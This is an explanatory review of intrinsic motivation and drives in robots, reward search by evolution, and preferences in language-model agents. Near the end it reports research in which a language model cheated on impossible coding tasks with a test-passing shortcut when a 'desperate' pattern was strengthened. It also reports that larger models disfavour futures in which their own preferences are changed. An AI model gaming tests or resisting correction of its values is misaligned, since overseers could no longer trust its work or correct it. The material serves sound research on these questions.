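A value system based on survival gives a robot nothing to do once it is safe. If the rover needed only fuel and water, it would fill both tanks, park beside the depot and wait until one ran low. It would not explore the next valley, even though it might need to know what is there when the depot runs out. In 1959 the psychologist Robert White argued that needs such as food, sex and physical safety can't explain why animals explore, and that exploration can be rewarding in itself. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) applied the argument to robots.

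A need for certainty doesn't reliably make an agent learn. In Psi, correct predictions satisfy this need, so the rover could keep it satisfied by facing a blank cliff, which is easy to predict. To make the rover leave, its designers have to reward learning itself, which is what *intrinsic motivation* means.

Intrinsic motivation is narrower than internal motivation. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, follow the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who tied intrinsic motivation to comparisons between pieces of information, such as what an animal expected and what it perceived. What the information is about doesn't matter, so a drive to seek surprises would work the same way if an engineer replaced the rover's camera with a microphone. The fuel drive is internal, because the rover generates the signal itself, but it isn't intrinsic, because it depends on one sensor measuring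 fuel.

### What the robot compares

Oudeyer and Kaplan sort the possible designs by the comparison they make.

- *Knowledge-based* designs compare the robot's predictions with what it then perceives. They include drives for novelty and for learning progress.
- *Competence-based* designs compare a goal that the robot set itself with what it achieved.
- *Morphological* designs compare signals that arrive at the same moment, without using memory. For example, a robot might get a reward whenever many of its sensors change together.

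An agent can know how something will behave without being competent to control it. The rover might predict exactly where a loose stone will roll but be unable to make it stop at a chosen spot. A competence drive would keep the rover practising, while a knowledge drive would lose its effect once the predictions were accurate.

### Why prediction error gets stuck on noise

The simplest knowledge-based reward is the robot's prediction error:

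E = distance between the predicted and the actual perception

reward = C × E

C is a constant. The reward is high in unfamiliar situations and should fall as the robot learns. Learning progress instead rewards the fall in the error:

reward = average earlier error in R − average recent error in R

R is a group of similar situations. Suppose a robot can watch a blank wall, a toy that rolls further when the robot pushes it harder, or a screen of random static. The table gives made-up average errors.

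| Tries with each object | Wall: error | Toy: error | Static: error | Toy: learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | – |
| 26–50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 51–75 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 76–100 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 101–125 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |

A robot that seeks prediction error starts with the toy. Once its error on the toy falls below 0.50, it turns to the static and never leaves, because static is unpredictable. A robot that seeks learning progress can make none on the wall or the static, so it stays with the toy until it has learned how the toy rolls.

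Getting stuck can also do damage. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that keeps driving fast into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

The grouping is essential because the robot would otherwise compare its latest error with its previous one regardless of what it was doing. Turning from the static to the wall would then give the robot a reward of 0.50, twice the most it ever gets from the toy, although it would have learned nothing. Oudeyer and Kaplan give a similar example of a robot that turns from a leaf in the wind to a white wall.

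Oudeyer and colleagues' system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, forms the groups itself. At first, it stores every experience in one region. When a region holds 250 experiences, the system splits it in two at the point that makes the outcomes within each part most alike. Each region has its own predictor and list of errors. Because the average error on static drifts by chance, the system averages over about 25 errors before comparing them with earlier ones. The robot usually picks the action with the highest expected progress, but sometimes acts at random.

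They call the robot's pursuit of learning progress a drive in the same sense as a drive to maintain food or heat. It persists across tasks, varies with the robot's history and operates before the robot is trained on any task. But it has no set-point, since the robot tries to keep its learning progress as high as possible. When an activity stops producing progress, as each eventually does, the drive continues.

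In a first simulation, a two-wheeled robot had to predict its distance from a toy that responded to sounds. Some pitches made the toy move at random, some made it jump to the robot, and others made it stop, in which case the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot concentrated first on the easy pitches that made the toy jump, then on those that made it stop, and avoided the random ones. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the distance from the stopped toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. For roughly the first 3,000 actions of a typical run, however, the random robot was ahead, because it spent a third of its time on the pitches that stopped the toy while the curious robot was still concentrating on the easy ones.

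### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat, with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The dog couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, crouch to bite and swing a leg. It controlled these movements by choosing five numbers: two for the direction of its head, one for the depth of the crouch, and two for the strength and angle of the swing. Its three sensors detected only whether an object was visible, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It had no information that biting works only when it faces something it can bite.

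In the run they describe in detail, the dog's activity went through these phases:

1. It tried everything equally often and rarely touched a toy.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
4. It bashed in all directions.
5. It looked around the edges of one object, which came in and out of view.
6. It bit the toy it could bite.
7. It bashed the toy it could bash.

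Each run on the real robot dog took most of a day, so the researchers used a simulation to collect statistics. They recorded several thousand of the dog's actions, trained a model of the play mat on them and ran the drive 200 times in that model. The simulated dog had a period of regular successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78 per cent. In 34 per cent of runs it went through the full sequence, looking first and aiming each action badly before aiming it well. It usually concentrated on biting before bashing.

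Nobody had programmed this order or rewarded the dog for hitting a toy, so the experiment shows that one general drive can produce a succession of activities. But the designers had supplied the bite and the swing, and the dog learned where to aim them. They had also put easily recognised tags on the toys and waited for everything to come to rest between actions. Oudeyer and colleagues did not repeat the 200 simulations with a drive for plain novelty, so the result doesn't show that the order depends on learning progress.

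The resemblance to infants is even looser. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that development in both has a typical order with exceptions. Some infants crawl before they can sit, and some simulated dogs bashed before they bit. But the dog's order has a simpler explanation. Looking has two settings, biting three and bashing four, so the dog moved from activities with fewer settings to activities with more. The researchers identified the stages by inspecting the real robot dog's curves, then checked how often that sequence appeared in the simulations. They did not measure infants, and they had little research to compare the dog with, since *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* describes work on infant curiosity as scarce beside work on artificial curiosity. Oudeyer and colleagues say that the system is not a model of human development and that children probably have many drives.

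### Four value systems on a Lego robot

A direct comparison of drives on one physical robot came from Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*. The robot was a Lego "crab" with one motor for the legs on each side and sensors for motor position, tilt and acceleration. The same learning method received its reward from one of four sources:

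- *Novelty* was high for postures the robot had not met recently.
- *Interest* was highest for moderately novel postures.
- *Competence* rewarded postures from which the robot was still learning.
- The baseline was a random number.

Each version ran five times for 4,000 steps, or about 30 minutes. Merrick measured how much of that time the robot spent repeating a cycle of movements. With each of the three drives, the robot spent more time on this than it did with random rewards, but less than half the total, and the amount did not differ significantly between drives. The main difference was in timing. Robots driven by novelty or interest repeated a cycle briefly and came back to it later, up to three times in all, while those driven by competence repeated it for longer and then usually did not return to it.

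None of the robots learned to walk, and mostly they just lifted and lowered their legs. The longest cycles had up to 106 postures but no evident function. A simpler Lego robot with one motor for all its legs had earlier learned to walk using a variant of the competence drive, so the crab may have failed partly because it had to coordinate two motors. The study ran each version five times for half an hour, so it could also have missed real differences between the drives.

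The stability measure can also be misleading. In one version of the interest drive, very familiar postures kept a tiny positive value. The robot with this version never moved, so it repeated its starting posture throughout and scored very high for stability.

Novelty did at least as well as interest even though the crab's sensors were noisy. Merrick suggests that random readings don't recur consistently enough to reinforce any action. Noise spread over all the sensors doesn't attract a robot to anything in particular, but the objection to novelty still applies to something like a screen of static, which is there every time the robot looks. Merrick's novelty drive also depended on how recently the robot had encountered a posture, not on prediction error, and none of the four versions rewarded learning progress.

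### Agents that choose their own goals

Tracking progress is harder when an agent has thousands of possible goals, because it can't keep testing itself on all of them. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, addressed this with a small language model that acts in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. Its goals range from picking up an object to growing a plant, a herbivore or a carnivore. A second copy of the model reads a goal and estimates the agent's chance of success, C. The progress on goal g is the change in that estimate:

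progress(g) = |C now(g) − C earlier(g)|

The agent practises goals in proportion to its progress on them, but picks some at random. If its estimated chance of growing a lion rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the progress is 0.3. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 counts the same, so the agent also returns to skills it is losing. Because the estimate is based on the wording of the goal, practice with one animal also updates the estimates for similar ones.

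The experiment used 25,000 goals, of which 80 per cent were impossible, for instance because the scene had no water. Only 0.1 per cent involved growing a carnivore, so an agent that picked goals at random would have tried one about once in 1,000 episodes. After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time in every category, averaged over eight training runs. An agent that tracked its progress on groups of goals defined by experts learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in a separate group. Such a grouping would rarely be available outside an experiment. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small models and controlled environment to open-ended learning in the real world.

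Learning progress on a goal also doesn't measure what the goal makes possible. The rover might improve slowly at climbing scree, yet need to climb it to reach everything on the plateau. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) therefore combined measured progress with a language model's estimates of how much each task would help with later ones and whether practising it now was likely to work. They tested this on 256 goals in the survival game Craftax. The benefit ranged from slightly faster learning to larger gains that lasted until the end of training, depending on how the learner transferred skills between tasks.

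These agents choose among goals, but people wrote the list of goals and the test for success. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) argues that even systems that generate their own goals rely on an engineered signal, such as novelty or learning progress, to define what counts as development.

### Curiosity in training language models

Researchers who train language models to reason use some of the same ideas, sometimes under different names. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) classifies several rewards as intrinsic motivation even though they have little to do with curiosity, including a model's confidence in its own answer and agreement among its answers. A reward for confidence is closer to what Oudeyer and Kaplan call familiarity motivation, which favours predictable situations and so typically doesn't lead to exploration.

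Other methods choose practice problems by difficulty. In a common training method, the model answers each problem several times and learns from the contrast between right and wrong answers. If it answers eight times, four right answers give 16 right-wrong pairs, one right answer gives seven, and eight right answers give none. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) therefore aims for problems that the model solves about half the time. In *TTSR* (2026), a model writes its own practice problems, and the part of its reward based on difficulty is highest when it solves them half the time. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) reports that choosing problems adaptively speeds up learning compared with sampling them evenly.

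Selecting problems that a model solves about half the time is a proxy for selecting those on which it is making progress, and it can fail in the same way as prediction error. If a model can only guess at a yes-or-no question, it will be right about half the time however long it practises. A rule based on difficulty would keep selecting that question, but one based on progress would drop it.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a curiosity bonus to the reward for correct answers to maths problems. The bonus B is the average surprise of the words in the model's answer, judged by the model's own probabilities, so it measures novelty and not progress:

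total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

Here r is the reward for correctness, ω is the weight of the bonus, α scales it and κ caps it. Suppose a right answer receives 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω at 1 and κ at 2. A very surprising right answer then receives 1.5 and a very surprising wrong one −0.5. The cap prevents the model from making up for a wrong answer by being unusual, and the reward penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one.

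The bonus raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four maths benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the share that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that gradually disappeared without it.

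The gain depended on phasing the bonus out. When Dai and colleagues kept it at full strength throughout, the average was 48.2, the same as with no bonus. The bonus is therefore a temporary aid to learning one kind of task, whereas a built-in drive would persist. The improvement is also small, given that it comes from a single set of scores with no measure of how much they vary across repeated training runs. Each year's two AIME papers have 30 problems in total, so the 2.5-point rise in average accuracy on each year's problems amounts to less than one extra problem solved.

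## Can drives be found by evolution or search?

Most designers of drives choose the needs and weights, watch what the agent does and adjust the numbers. Dai and colleagues tuned their curiosity bonus by this kind of trial and error. A computer can do this work instead by testing many agents with different inner rewards and keeping the ones that do well. The designer then only has to define what counts as doing well.

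Such a search has two levels. Suppose engineers want a rover that maps as much ground as possible.

1. They simulate 1,000 rovers, each with its own random weights for fuel, water and certainty.
2. Each rover learns during one simulated mission from a reward based on its own weights. It gets no points for mapping.
3. The engineers measure how much ground each rover mapped, discard the worst rovers and make slightly altered copies of the best.
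4. They repeat this for many generations.

The outer-level measure is *fitness*, which is reproductive success for an animal and the area mapped for these rovers. Each rover learns only from its inner reward, while selection depends only on fitness. Sloman relied on the same separation to argue that a motive can exist because it helped an animal's ancestors.

An animal can't learn from fitness directly, because it would find out how many descendants it had only after its life was over. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, therefore argue that learning needs an innate evaluation of how actions affect fitness. Pain is one example, since many things that hurt an animal also reduce its chances of reproducing. They add that this evaluation must evolve along with the behaviour it judges. Information from the senses indicates only very indirectly how well an individual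 is doing, but *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may turn it into reinforcement signals that the individual generates for itself.

### Creatures that inherit their values

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures living on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. Each creature had two small neural networks. The *action network* turned what the creature perceived into a movement, and the *evaluation network* turned the same perceptions into one number for how good the situation was. Creatures inherited the starting weights of both networks. During a creature's life, experience changed only the action network.

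The reward at each step was the change in the evaluation:

reward = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

If a movement raised the rating from a creature's evaluation network, the creature became more likely to repeat that movement in a similar situation. The simulation did not specify that plants were good, but a creature whose network happened to rate nearby plants highly would learn to approach them, eat more and have more chances to reproduce.

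Rohde and Di Paolo's robots lost their light-seeking when evolution selected for a high value signal. Selection among Ackley and Littman's creatures depended on survival and reproduction, so a creature would gain no advantage by rating every situation as excellent.

Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of creatures: those that both learned and evolved, those that only learned, those that only evolved, those with fixed random networks, and those that wandered at random. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests and left out settings such as the learning rate, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of creature. A trial ended when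 the last creature died, or after 2,000 steps.

| Creatures | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 |
| Random movement | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

The first two rank in the same order as in the original study, but the gap between them is only 6 per cent. The creatures that only learned inherited nothing, so selection had not shaped the evaluations they learned from. They still outlasted the creatures with fixed networks by 109 steps, and adding evolution gained only another 61. In this version, being able to change behaviour at all seems to help more than having good values.

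Evolution may also have had too little time. Ackley and Littman's best-known observations come from runs of more than three million steps. Over that time, ordinary selection can gradually turn learned behaviour, such as approaching plants, into inborn behaviour. This is the *Baldwin effect*. A *shielding effect* can follow, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad learning system from selection. For example, a rover that drives to depots from its first day might carry an evaluation that rates depots as bad. This would not show in its behaviour until a longer mission gave it time to unlearn the inborn habit.

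Replacing the neural networks mattered more than inheritance. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo instead used short lists of if-then rules that creatures could adjust by learning. Populations with these rules lasted 1,277 steps with learning and evolution, and 1,149 with learning alone, which was still longer than populations with neural networks lasted with both.

Learning can work against evolution when the inner reward leaves something out. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided when to mate, and rewarded them according to their energy. This was a reasonable reward, but the agents learned to lose interest in mating. Adding a positive reward for each mating solved the problem. Learning then kept populations alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction.

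### The best reward for a limited agent

Engineers could avoid such omissions by using the score itself as the agent's reward. The rover would then earn one point per square metre mapped and nothing else. The *optimal reward problem* concerns when a different reward would produce a higher score. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe it as a problem in which a designer has one reward function that evaluates the agent's behaviour and can choose another to guide it.

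Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best inner reward r* as:

r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is everything that happens during the life of an agent that learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The average covers many environments. The score is one of the rewards in the search, so on this average the winning reward can never do worse than the score. The experiments test how much better the winning reward can do, and what it rewards.

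#### A thirst that earns no points

In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. These corners changed from one life to the next. The agent scored a point for every step it wasn't hungry, and eating satisfied it for only one step. Drinking earned no points, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. After a drink, its thirst returned with a 10 per cent chance at each step.

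Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best was:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward included some penalty of this kind, but when the penalty was too large, the agent kept its thirst down so carefully that it ate too little.

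The search had made avoiding thirst, which was only a means of getting food, a goal in itself. An agent rewarded only for food could in principle work out that it has to drink, but that would take up part of its limited life. With a built-in penalty for thirst, it doesn't have to work out that thirst matters. It still has to learn where the water is, because the location differs from life to life and so can't be built into a fixed reward.

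#### A bird that eats more by caring less about food

In the second experiment, from Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the best reward differed much more from the score. A simulated bird lived on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird's score was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

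The bird could see a worm only from the same square. It learned a model of its world and planned with it, but the model had no record of which corridors the bird had just checked. The model also predicted food wherever the bird had found food before. A bird rewarded only for eating could therefore get stuck and stop searching.

The researchers let the reward combine two terms:

reward = a × fed + b × (1 − 1/c)

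"Fed" is 1 just after the bird eats and 0 otherwise. c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is 0 when c is 1, 0.5 when c is 2 and 0.9 when c is 10.

| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

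The bird with the best reward ate more than 370 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating, although little of its reward was for food. It earned 0.89 for taking an action it hadn't taken for ten steps, about six times as much as for being fed. Someone who saw only this reward would conclude that the designers mainly wanted the bird to wander.

The wandering term also comes close to a drive. It grows while the bird neglects an action, falls when the bird takes that action, and operates from the first day to the last. The shaping bonuses from Ng's theorem could not have freed the bird, because they leave the best policy unchanged, and the best policy for eating under the bird's faulty model was to stay stuck.

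#### Why limits matter

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute the gap to the agent's limitations. They put the bird back in the corridors, this time with the worm always visible, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was at most eight steps away, so a bird that could plan eight steps ahead did as well as possible with the score as its reward. With zero steps of planning, the bird moved randomly whatever its reward. Between these extremes, the best inner reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

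They also compared the bird that couldn't see distant worms with one that kept track of the corridors it had checked. Over 200,000 steps, the bird with the better memory ate 0.115 worms per step, and the bird with the best inner reward ate 0.075. The best inner reward therefore let the bird eat about two-thirds as many worms as the one with better memory, without changing how it remembered or planned.

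Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's score. Samuelson and Swinkels, quoted by Singh and colleagues, make the same argument about people. If people fully understood how the world works, evolution would favor wanting only descendants. Because their understanding is incomplete, it favors wanting food and sex as well. This fits the view of Silver and colleagues that a good enough learner needs no separate fuel drive, but "good enough" is a high standard, since the bird in the corridors fell short of it with only nine squares to deal with.

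#### Play before there is any food

The search also produced something like curiosity. In a third experiment, food was available only in closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 when none was. The agent therefore spent those 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, and it already knew the way to them when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning when the food appeared.

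Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. Eating and playing with boxes both earn reward because they led to higher fitness, though playing did so less directly. Oudeyer and Kaplan do distinguish intrinsic motivation, by what the agent compares. The two accounts can both be right, since Oudeyer and Kaplan describe how a reward works and Singh and colleagues explain why an agent has it.

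These searches found weights for ingredients that people had already chosen. The researchers included the time since the bird's last similar action because they expected it to encourage systematic exploration, and the search then set two weights. Trying nearly every combination also becomes impossible as the number of ingredients grows. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* describes later methods that make larger searches practical by gradually adjusting the reward in the direction that improves the score.

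### Evolved rewards in the Cyber Rodent robots

Kenji Doya's group applied the idea to a real robot, the Cyber Rodent. It was built for *embodied evolution*, in which robots pass on and vary their programs while they operate. Uchibe and Doya gave the robots external rewards for avoiding collisions, recharging from battery packs and "mating" by exchanging software. Evolution then found useful inner rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots. Such rewards encourage a robot to approach a battery pack before it has ever recharged from one.

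As Singh and colleagues describe the method, the external rewards constrained learning, while the robot tried to maximise the evolved rewards. For the rover, this would be like exploring as much as possible while mapping at least 100 square metres a day. Uchibe and Doya's learning method was supposed to guarantee that the final behaviour would not differ from what the external rewards implied. This protects the designers' aims but requires them to state those aims in advance, which Singh and colleagues wanted to avoid.

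Elfwing and colleagues used evolution to find shaping bonuses and settings such as learning rates. They evolved solutions in a simulation of the Cyber Rodent and then transferred them to the physical robot.

### Selection without an inner reward

Selection can also work without an inner level of learning. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior* (2025) simulates more than 60,000 agents at a time, which collect resources, survive and reproduce on a grid of a million squares. The agents have no reward, and their behaviour changes only when parents pass on mutated copies of their policies.

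*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) uses selection of this kind to argue for a new component in AI agents. This component, the "id", would determine whether the agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing, and a language model, the "ego", would work out how to do it. The terms come from psychoanalysis, but here they refer only to this division of labour. The experiment tests one premise, that useful direction can arise without a task reward in a component too small to reason.

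In Shkolnikov's simulation, a controller steers a body around a virtual Petri dish that contains food. Each controller has an internal clock that runs twenty times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, a mutated copy of a controller chosen at random from those still alive takes over the same body. Controllers that stay near food last longer, so they are more likely to be alive when a replacement is due. The controller never observes its clock and receives no score. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes and repeated each condition with three random seeds.

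#### An unintended push

In the first world, a weak guidance signal already pushed the body towards the food's approximate position. Selection produced a nearly constant backward push instead of the sensor-based steering Shkolnikov expected. The push slowed the body so much that its heading stopped updating, and together with the guidance signal it held the body just inside the food zone. A controller that read no sensors could do the same.

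Shkolnikov showed with a hand-written controller that steering by the sensors would have worked better, but the population had converged on a solution that was easier to reach.

#### Sensing, and a sensor that changed its meaning

Shkolnikov then redesigned the world so that the guidance signal was out of date and a constant push no longer worked well. Controllers with just twenty adjustable numbers came to use the direction of the food. Their share of time near food rose from 0.034 in the starting population to 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 in the three runs, compared with 0.405 for the best constant push and 0.674 for the hand-written controller. Performance fell sharply when Shkolnikov removed the signal for the food's direction, which showed that the controllers relied on it.

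In the third world, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in that signal halfway through the run. Populations that could no longer change steered away from the food and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near it. Populations that kept mutating and also inherited their mutation size recovered to above 0.405 in all three runs. Recovery was less reliable when the mutation size was fixed. With one fixed size, populations stayed near zero in every run, and with another they reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048.

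Moving the food to a different source had a milder effect. The populations that could still change reached 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715, compared with 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 for those that couldn't.

#### How much this supports an artificial id

Shkolnikov acknowledges that survival still acts as a fitness criterion for the population, and claims only that the controller itself receives no objective. But someone chose to make food slow the clock by a factor of twenty, and that choice has much the same effect as a reward for staying near food. Three runs per condition are enough to show that the effect can happen, but not how reliably it does.

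The controllers also don't have drives in the sense of a signal that grows with a deficit. They turn sensor readings directly into forces, and no part of them tracks how long the body has gone without food. No single controller learns, either. When left and right were swapped, a controller with the old mapping kept steering the wrong way until its time ran out.

One of Ackley and Littman's creatures might have coped better. With an inherited evaluation that rated a stronger food signal as better, it could have noticed that its movements were weakening the signal and corrected them within its lifetime. But it would have been worse off when the food moved to the other source, because its evaluation would then have been wrong and only selection could have replaced it. An inherited value therefore helps with changes that leave the value correct.

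The main reason for wanting an id is that it could carry its state from one task to the next. Neither this ability nor the proposed pairing with a language model has been tested.

### What selection installs

Engineers who select agents by a score get whatever traits produced high scores in the environments they used. The bird's designers wanted it to find worms, but the reward they ended up with mostly made it seek variety. This worked in the corridors. Where food stayed in one place, the same reward would keep leading the bird away from it.

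Selection also puts almost no pressure on some reward values. The best reward function in the food-and-water world gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, twice as much as for being fed and not thirsty. The agent couldn't eat while thirsty, so it could be in that state only when thirst returned just as it ate, which happened at about one meal in ten. The exact value would therefore have had little effect on its score. But the same reward function would give the agent a reason to stay thirsty in a new world where it could eat while thirsty but thirst damaged its body.

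A search can also favor the wrong drive when two things always occur together during it. If every simulated depot has a radio mast, a rover that values masts will map as much ground as one that values fuel, and the engineers' score can't separate them. On the real planet, the rover that values masts may park beside a relay station and run out of fuel. Varying the environments helps, as it did when Singh and colleagues moved the food and water between lives, but engineers can vary only what they think of. Shkolnikov had to notice the backward push and build a world in which it failed before getting controllers that used their sensors.

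Good behaviour during the search is weak evidence of good values, especially if inborn habits can mask a bad evaluation. Engineers can read an inner reward that consists of a few numbers, but they have to test one that is a network, for example by showing the rover a mast without fuel and a depot without a mast before launch.

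## Do language-model agents have drives, and does adding them help?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text, and a language-model agent is one connected to software that carries out its decisions. Developers first train the network to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then to respond as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, compares the model to an author writing about this character. Developers train the character to be intelligent, helpful, harmless and honest, but they can't specify what it should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

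Whoever deploys the agent supplies the rest of its direction. A prompt sets the objective, such as mapping the northern rim of a crater. The surrounding software calls the model, carries out the action it chooses and adds the result to the model's input. It repeats this until a stopping condition is met, for example when the model marks the job finished or the budget runs out.

### Trained dispositions and the three tests

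Suppose a language model controls the rover. Its helpfulness and reluctance to cause harm persist when the operators change the task, although a prompt that assigns it another character can weaken them. They come from general training, not training for this job, and they affect its behaviour on its first day, before it has learned anything about craters. Trained dispositions therefore largely meet two of the tests for a built-in drive.

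Tendencies such as helpfulness in language-model agents fail the test that a drive must have a state of its own. The model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, and the software runs the model only when there is something to respond to. A rover run by a language model doesn't become more eager to help after a month idle, so its helpfulness is closer to a standing predisposition than to a need.

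### Preferences that are consistent but don't build up

Some researchers argue that training gives models values that nobody chose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and fitted a utility to each event. In their model, utilities vary randomly around an average μ with a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is:

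P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, the scaled difference is 0.6 and the model should choose x about 73 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better, with circular preferences falling below 1 per cent in the largest. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

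Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that such choices come from a single ranking. They tested seven models whose weights are publicly available. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one noisy ranking.

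Chawla and colleagues' main statistical test assumes the same kind of noise for every option, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let each event have its own spread. Unequal spreads can cause some of the irregularities that Chawla and colleagues measured, but not a true cycle like the one with the athlete. The mixtures of rankings also need not reflect competing values. It took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to explain one model's answers about which American city had more people, which is a question of fact.

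A drive weakens as it is satisfied, so even a perfectly consistent ranking of preferences would not be a drive. Mazeika and colleagues combined answers from independent samples, so their method would treat any rise and fall in a preference as noise. To test for a drive, an experimenter could offer a model the choice between writing a poem and formatting a table, let it write ten poems, and then offer the choice again. If the model had a need to write poetry, its preference for the poem should be weaker the second time. A control model would read ten poems by someone else, in case the text alone changed the choice.

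A preference might also guide choices without making the model try harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models and then asked them to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in half the prompts and low in the other half. Three language models judged the work without seeing the promises.

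| Comparison | How often the first version won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices that Zhou and Ackerman held out for testing, but promising the models outcomes they preferred did not reliably improve the quality of their work. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives had no effect. The models could do better work, since the effort instruction improved it. They also didn't ignore the promises altogether, since harmful outcomes made their work worse.

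This result is compatible with the experiment on paintings. A model may pick what it ranks highest when asked to choose, but not work harder to bring it about. The promised funding was also hypothetical, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost. Their experiment is still good evidence against assuming that a measured preference acts as a motive in every setting.

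### Internal states that follow events

Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion-related patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that rise and fall. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity and extracted a pattern for each emotion. They could then measure a pattern while the model did other tasks or strengthen it artificially, which they call steering.

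In one experiment, the model had to write code that added up lists of numbers impossibly fast. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model's attempts failed. It weakened when the model passed the tests with a shortcut that worked only for regularly spaced numbers. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated in about 5 per cent of attempts when the researchers suppressed the pattern and about 70 per cent when they strengthened it.

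Steering also changed what the model preferred. The researchers used the Elo scale, known from chess, to score 64 activities by how often the model chose them over others. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303.

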